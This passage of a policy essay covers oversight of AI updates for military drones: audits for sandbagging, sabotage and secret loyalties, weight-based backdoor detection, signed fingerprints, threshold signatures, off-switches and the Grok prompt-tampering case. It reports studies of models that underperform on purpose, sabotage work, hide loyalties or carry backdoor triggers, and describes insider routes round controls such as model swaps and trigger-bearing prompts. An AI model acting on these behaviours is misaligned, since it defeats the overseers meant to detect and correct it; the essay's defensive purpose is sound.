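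The experiment involved one model and one objective, so it doesn't give a general success rate. It also didn't test whether the teams would raise false alarms about harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did. A team at the UK AI Security Institute spent 160 person-hours on five models, of which two deliberately underperformed in some tests and three were harmless but had distracting quirks. The team missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Training the models further gave the team more evidence, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

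Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade audits, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 transcripts. A signatory who reads only an audit's summary could miss similar evidence, so the file should also include the worst transcripts.

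The largest of these studies is AuditBench, for which Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success. The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

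Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best questioning tools. This seems to conflict with Marks's experiment, but his successful teams also had the training data, which may have been more useful than access to the model's internals. AuditBench also used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as its investigator, and a stronger one might do better.

Examining a model's weights could eventually help. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, and it detected every planted trigger in experiments on small models. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because their makers had trained them at a different speed, but a correction removed both false alarms. A method this sensitive to training details needs far more testing before anyone uses it on a military model.

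Auditors also need to know how often ordinary models misbehave. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) found misbehaviour by Gemini models in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated runs, much of it explained by overeagerness. A few transcripts showing misbehaviour therefore do not prove that someone tampered with an update, though they may be reason enough to reject it.

Suppose one update in 100 is corrupt, and an audit flags 58 per cent of corrupt updates and 10 per cent of clean ones. Out of 1,000 updates, it would flag about six of the ten corrupt ones and 99 clean ones, so only about one in 18 flagged updates would be corrupt. A clean result would reduce the chance of corruption from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 210. The false alarm rate is invented, but the example shows why a flag should lead to closer investigation and why a clean audit should not be enough for approval.

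### What the approval file should contain

For every serious change, the signatories should receive a file with at least four parts.

| Part of the file | What a signatory can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new specification, instructions and settings, with the differences marked | Whether anyone has openly changed whose orders prevail | How the model will act on the new wording |
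| Record of training data and history of code changes | Who added what, when and from where | Side effects, or a few planted examples among millions |
| Comparison of both versions on fixed scenarios | Which behaviour changed, and by how much | Behaviour outside the scenarios, or only in real use |
| Independent audit, with the worst transcripts | Whether outsiders found anything hidden | A very narrow or well-hidden loyalty |

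The file should also identify the exact version the auditors examined, by a fingerprint of the model's files.

The test scenarios should include unlawful domestic orders, such as surrounding a court, firing on protesters or keeping parliament from meeting. Each should have a lawful counterpart, such as searching for flood victims near the same court, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. Some scenarios should involve a forged emergency decree, and others a dispute in which the model is told to stand aside.

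Testers should also give the same order in the names of different people. If the model refuses an order from an invented general but obeys it from the president, the signatories will want to know why. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that defenders can make use of the fact that a secret loyalty favours a specific actor. Only a limited number of people could plausibly use a country's army to seize power, so testers can try all of their names. But a loyalty might appear only under narrow conditions, so even testing every name would not rule one out.

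The tests should resemble the model's real job as closely as possible. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model more safety training in chat, it did well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. If a drone's model will issue flight commands in a fixed data format, asking for its opinions in ordinary prose would be a poor test.

The person proposing the change can supply the text, data and code, but the test office should run the comparison and an outside auditor should write the audit. The signatories should add some scenarios of their own and keep them secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass them.

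The staff time needed for audits seems manageable. The British team spent 240 person-hours on five models across both phases. At that rate, auditing 20 changes a year would take 960 hours, about half of one person's working year, although the team's results suggest a military audit would need more hours. For an emergency change, the two signatories on duty might have only an automated comparison to rely on, and the audit could follow before the full group decides whether to keep the change.

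### What secrecy costs

An enemy who stole the file could use the targeting model's weights to practise fooling it, and could learn from the test scenarios what the ministry fears. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only query a model, from white-box access, which covers its weights, design and training data. Grey-box access lies in between. The risks it lists include theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen passwords.

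Proposed safeguards include letting auditors see only what they need, and only for a limited time. A ministry could also require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take the model's weights away. Most signatories would not need the weights or the full training data and could receive a shorter file. But whoever shortens the file can leave out the embarrassing parts, so the auditor should shorten it rather than the person who wants the change.

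Keeping auditors out also leaves testing to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalties to a company or a foreign state but less reason to look for loyalty to itself. Dillingham and colleagues note that every institution now able to evaluate advanced models for the US government belongs to the executive branch, and that the results are classified. They want Congress to set up an independent technical team with a legal right to test the models. Under the US Constitution, such a team probably could not sign off on changes, but it could write the independent audit and send Congress a copy.

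### Approving a change without proof

Help Net Security doubts that anyone can yet prove what a military model will do. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one with an identical first stage. A model's weights and code give no comparable sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or follow a launch order it should refuse. Research into models' internals has not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts.

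Checking a changed model is somewhat easier for a single ministry than the comparison with treaties suggests. Soviet and American inspectors were checking on a rival, while a ministry can demand its own suppliers' weights, data and logs, and has an approved version to compare with. But even full access would not give it proof, since the British team could examine its models' internals and still flagged the wrong ones.

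Signatories also approve new aircraft without proof, but engineers understand how a wing fails much better than how a language model does. The lack of proof is therefore a good reason to limit what a model can do if the signatories are wrong about it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring AI systems in use and blocking harmful behaviour, because no one may ever be certain of a model's integrity. For the border drones, a short program outside the model could block any flight beyond the permitted zone, and the signatories could have experts read every line of it.

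No short program can decide whether an order is lawful, so some of the most important rules will have to stay in the model, where the evidence is weakest. Whoever proposes a level 3 change should have to show that it is safe, and signatories should be free to refuse simply because they find the file unconvincing. If they refuse, the drones would keep rules that the signatories have already approved and testers have had longer to observe.

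## Making sure that only the approved version runs

If signatories refuse an update, the drones keep their old rules only if nobody can load it without approval. Approved files also have to get from the supplier's computers to 200 drones on an airfield. An insider could swap the files on the way, edit them after they arrive, or bypass the signatories. In 2025, somebody bypassed xAI's review process for changes to Grok's instructions.

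### How Grok's instructions changed

The edit that made Grok post about "white genocide" took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. According to Newsday (2025), the subject came up even when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got a reply about the same subject. A chatbot's answers usually vary, but these all made nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had hard-coded them. She also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake, because the answer came up far more often than intended. A more careful edit might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

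xAI took nearly two days to explain. Besides stricter reviews, the statement reproduced by VentureBeat promised that the company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. The February edit had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Trump, and an xAI co-founder said the employee had made it without asking anyone.

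Publishing the prompts helped outsiders. In mid-July Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit in which xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an earlier failure, on 7 July, came from an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which brought back discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI took it offline. A reviewer who watched only the main prompt would probably have missed this change.

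Publication also didn't prove that Grok was running the published text. A ministry needs a way to stop its drones from running anything else.

### From the engineer to the signatories

Suppose the enemy starts covering its tanks with a new kind of netting, and an engineer at the supplier retrains the border drones' recognition model to recognize tanks covered by it. The result is version 12 of the drones' software.

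Under separation of duties, an engineer writes the change, another person reviews it, and others test, sign and install it, without access to each other's tools. The engineer could still hide a harmful edit among hundreds of harmless ones, or ask a friend to review it. Having someone else pick the reviewer would help.

An insider could also substitute different material when a computer turns the reviewed code and data into finished files. With ordinary software, two teams can each build the program and check that they get identical files. This is much harder with AI because training rarely gives the same result twice. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out tampering. The signatories should therefore approve the files that the testers examined rather than the code and data used to make them.

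### What a fingerprint can and cannot show

A model fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's files. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one weight among billions gives a completely different fingerprint, and anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation.

An insider might prepare a harmless version and a harmful one, and adjust both until their fingerprints match. With SHA-256, this would require about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which at a billion billion a second would take several hundred times the age of the universe. Older methods, such as MD5, are much weaker. The makers of Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012, exploited a weakness in MD5 to pass their program off as a Microsoft update.

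A matching fingerprint shows that the files haven't changed since the testers examined them, but not that the values in them are good. If the auditors missed a hidden loyalty in version 12, the fingerprints will still match and every drone will load it.

A fingerprint also covers only the files used to calculate it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the phrase that triggers a backdoor. The model would then behave differently even though its weights still matched their fingerprint. The signatories should therefore approve a list with a fingerprint for every file that affects the drones' behaviour.

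| Item on the signed list | What an insider could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Swap in a model he had trained himself |
| System prompt | Add a sentence about whose orders come first |
| Settings | Lower the confidence threshold or extend the permitted zone |
| Documents the model looks up | Slip in a forged emergency decree |
| Outside filters | Switch them off |
| Version number | Bring back an old version |

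Banerjee calls the first of these a model swap attack and notes that it gets around every protection of the training data.

Some of these items change too often for anyone to sign every version. A commander may need to move the edge of the permitted zone every day, so the signatories could sign an outer boundary and let the commander set the zone within it. Documents are harder to handle this way. A weapon could use a small signed library, but nobody is going to sign every memo that the assistants on GenAI.mil can read.

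### A key that nobody holds

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers. The signer uses a secret private key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If one official held the private key, whoever stole it could release any update. With a threshold signature, at least six of the border fleet's eight signatories must sign together.

In the simplest case, only two people have to agree. The secret is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. One signatory gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone could lie on a line that crosses the axis at any height. To require six signatories, the designers replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine, and they do the arithmetic with very large whole numbers. Each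 signatory uses their point, which is a share of the key, to compute part of a signature without pooling it with the others. Six of these parts combine into a complete signature that a drone can check.

If one technician created the key and split it, he could keep a copy. The signatories' devices should therefore generate the shares jointly, so the complete key never exists in one place.

An insider could also show the signatories one file and have them sign another. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit this way. Several people had to approve each transfer, but the thieves had tampered with the web page the approvers used to check it. Each signatory should use their own device to check that the file's fingerprint matches the one in the auditor's report.

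Alternatively, the eight could sign separately and the drone could count the signatures, which is simpler and shows who signed. A threshold signature lets the ministry replace a signatory without changing the key stored in every drone, but the ministry then needs a separate record of who took part.

### On the drone and in the log

When version 12 reaches a drone, a small program on board calculates the fingerprints of the files and compares them with the signed list. It also checks the list's signature with the stored public key. If either check fails, the drone keeps version 11.

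A check at start-up won't detect an edit made afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically comparing running models with the approved fingerprint, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. These comparisons matter even more for a model in the supplier's cloud, where the ministry can't inspect the files itself. A chip in the server could sign a statement of which files the server had loaded, though the ministry would then have to trust the chip's maker.

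A maintenance technician could open a drone and replace the stored public key with his own. Tamper-evident seals and spot checks by another unit would make this riskier for him, and he would have to do it one drone at a time.

The final step is to record the release in a log kept by someone outside the ministry, such as parliament's auditors. Banerjee and Aarne want such logs to show who approved a model, what testing took place and how the model should behave. If each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, nobody can rewrite an old entry without altering all the later ones.

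A dishonest official could leave a release out of the log. To prevent this, the drones could reject any release without a signed receipt from the log's keeper. Six corrupt signatories could still approve a harmful update, but they would need the keeper's help to keep it out of the log.

The log does not need to contain the files, so it gives an enemy very little information. However, if the enemy knew the format of the settings file, they could calculate the fingerprint for every threshold from 1 to 100 and find the one that matches the log. Adding a long random number to the file would prevent this.

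### What American rules already include

Most of these measures are already in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. One control lets a computer run only programs on an approved list, which can name specific versions, and NIST suggests checking the programs with digital signatures or fingerprints. Another, quoted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CM-14*, blocks the installation of chosen components unless they carry a recognised digital signature. The catalogue also includes moving logs to a separate system. NIST revised it in August 2025 to make software updates more secure (NIST, 2025).

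Dual authorisation is the control closest to change approval. *Dual Authorization*, from myctrl.tools, requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to the parts of a system that an organisation selects. Both must be able to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation approved. The guidance also suggests rotating the job among different people, which makes collusion harder.

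But organisations choose many of their controls from this catalogue, and dual authorisation appears to be optional. Open Security Architecture lists automatic enforcement of access limits in the standard set for high-impact systems, but not dual authorisation. A related control that requires two people for sensitive commands isn't in any of the standard sets in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems*. National security systems use a separate selection of controls, so some weapons programmes may well require dual authorisation.

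The Pentagon's September software instruction, DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), goes further on tampering by requiring a secure, automated build process and a "cryptographically verifiable chain of custody" for software and its components. This would make it much harder to swap a file between the supplier and the airfield. But the section on supply-chain integrity doesn't set how many people must approve a release. The instruction defines software as programs and the material needed to produce them, which leaves room for dispute over whether a threshold or a system prompt is covered. It also excludes prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use, and lets any part of the department apply for an exception.

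### What nuclear controls can offer

The United States has guarded its nuclear weapons against insiders for decades. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Many weapons also have a coded lock, so a crew can't arm them without a code from higher command. The Air Force must certify software that controls its nuclear weapons before anyone uses it. For the most critical programs, a team independent of the developer searches the code for mistakes and sabotage. Modified software may need to be certified again.

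Such locks work only if the people in charge want them to. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, because commanders worried more about delay than misuse. The Air Force has denied this.

The two-person rule, the independent search for sabotage and a lock controlled from outside the unit would all suit armed drones, but nuclear certification would be too slow for them. A system that relays messages to American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, while the border drones receive 300 updates a year.

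The ministry could divide the drones' software into two parts. The first would contain the program that checks signatures and the one that blocks flights beyond the permitted zone. Both are short and seldom need to change, so independent analysts could spend months examining them, as they do for nuclear weapons. The second part, the recognition model, could then change more often within the limits that those programs enforce.

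### Jamming, theft and old versions

A drone can check a signature without a connection because it carries the public key. But a disconnected drone can't receive notice that the signatories have withdrawn a version. It also has to drop an emergency change on its own after 72 hours, so it needs a copy of the last fully approved version and a clock that its crew can't turn back. When the time runs out, it should return to that version rather than shut down, because otherwise an enemy could disarm the fleet by jamming it for three days.

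A thief who steals five of the eight key shares can't approve an update, but he can keep them until he steals a sixth. The signatories can prevent this by replacing all the shares every month and destroying the old ones. The public key stays the same, but new shares don't work with old ones, so the thief has to steal six within a month. Deputies in other cities should hold shares too, because otherwise a missile that killed three of the eight signatories would leave the other five unable to approve an update.

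Threats are harder to deal with than theft. For updates that aren't urgent, the ministry could wait 48 hours between signing and release, and let any signatory withdraw during that time. An official who signed because someone was holding her family could then withdraw once they were safe. Her device could also accept a second PIN that appears to work but warns the other signatories. Neither measure helps if a leader can hold all eight signatories for two days.

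Old versions are dangerous because their signatures remain valid. Suppose version 7 allowed strikes in a town that the signatories have since removed from the permitted zone. An insider could reinstall version 7 without forging a signature. The usual defence is a counter in the drone that only goes up, so that a drone with version 12 won't load an earlier version.

But sometimes the ministry urgently needs to return to an earlier version. The Pentagon's instruction lists rollback among the features that software must have, and if version 12 started hitting buses, the ministry would not want to wait for six new signatures. When the signatories approve version 12, they could also sign the files of version 11 under the number 13. A duty officer could then install version 13 at once, but not version 7, because nobody had signed it again under a higher number.

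### A leader who orders the checks removed

A president could order engineers to write a version without the signature check. But the drones would load it only if it carried a valid signature, so he would still need six signatories. Without them, he would have to send technicians to replace the stored key by hand. In the hypothetical force of 10,000 drones, if each replacement took an hour, 50 technicians would need five working weeks to convert them all. The 3,000 drones needed to hold the capital would take about eight working days. That is worryingly fast, but he would need 50 people to keep quiet instead of three.

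This works only if there is no master key for emergencies. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders at AI companies often have the authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a legitimate need. Ministries have such people too. Without a master key, though, if the signatories lost too many shares, the fleet could not receive updates until technicians had visited every drone. The ministry should probably accept that drawback, because using such visits to install an unapproved version would be slow and hard to hide.

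A leader could also leave the old drones unchanged and order new ones without the check. A signature can't prevent that, so whoever pays for or inspects the new drones would have to notice the missing check and refuse them.

### What an off-switch adds

A hard-coded off-switch is a circuit or short fixed program, separate from the AI model, that disables a drone's weapons or sends the drone home. Unlike the other checks, it still works when the signatories have approved a bad version and every fingerprint matches.

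One kind of switch works only when the drone receives a signed stop order, which a plotter could jam. The other kind disables the weapons unless the drone regularly receives signed permission to keep them live, so jamming that signal would disarm the drone. A ministry could use stop orders at the border, where an enemy will certainly try jamming, and require daily permission for armed flights over the country's own cities. The drone would need to determine its location correctly, and a skilled attacker can fake satellite navigation signals.

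Whoever holds the switch can disarm part of the country's forces, so choosing who holds it matters as much as choosing the signatories. A head of state who held it alone could disarm the units most likely to resist him. An American supplier probably couldn't hold it, because Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that companies can't disable systems that troops depend on.

The duty officer should have a switch to ground the fleet alone in an emergency. Tenable's *AC-3(2)* reproduces a version of NIST's control on sensitive commands that likewise doesn't require two people to approve a command when public safety needs an immediate response. But the officer might be part of the plot, or the plotters might only have to arrest that one person to keep the fleet from being grounded. The ministry could also give switches to a judge on call, an auditor chosen by parliament and a commander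 from another force, and let any two of them ground the fleet for 24 hours.

Like any emergency limit, the order should apply to the whole fleet, and six of the eight signatories could lift it early or extend it. An enemy who bribed two holders of the switch could still leave the border without drones for a day, so the army would need some crewed defences there. In the United States, giving the switch to anyone outside the executive would raise the same constitutional objections as making them a signatory.

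Most drones can't fly for long without people to refuel and rearm them, so ground crews can already stop them, though more slowly than an off-switch would. For example, crews who saw drones circling parliament could refuse to service them. A ministry should have a tested off-switch in place before it automates this work as well.
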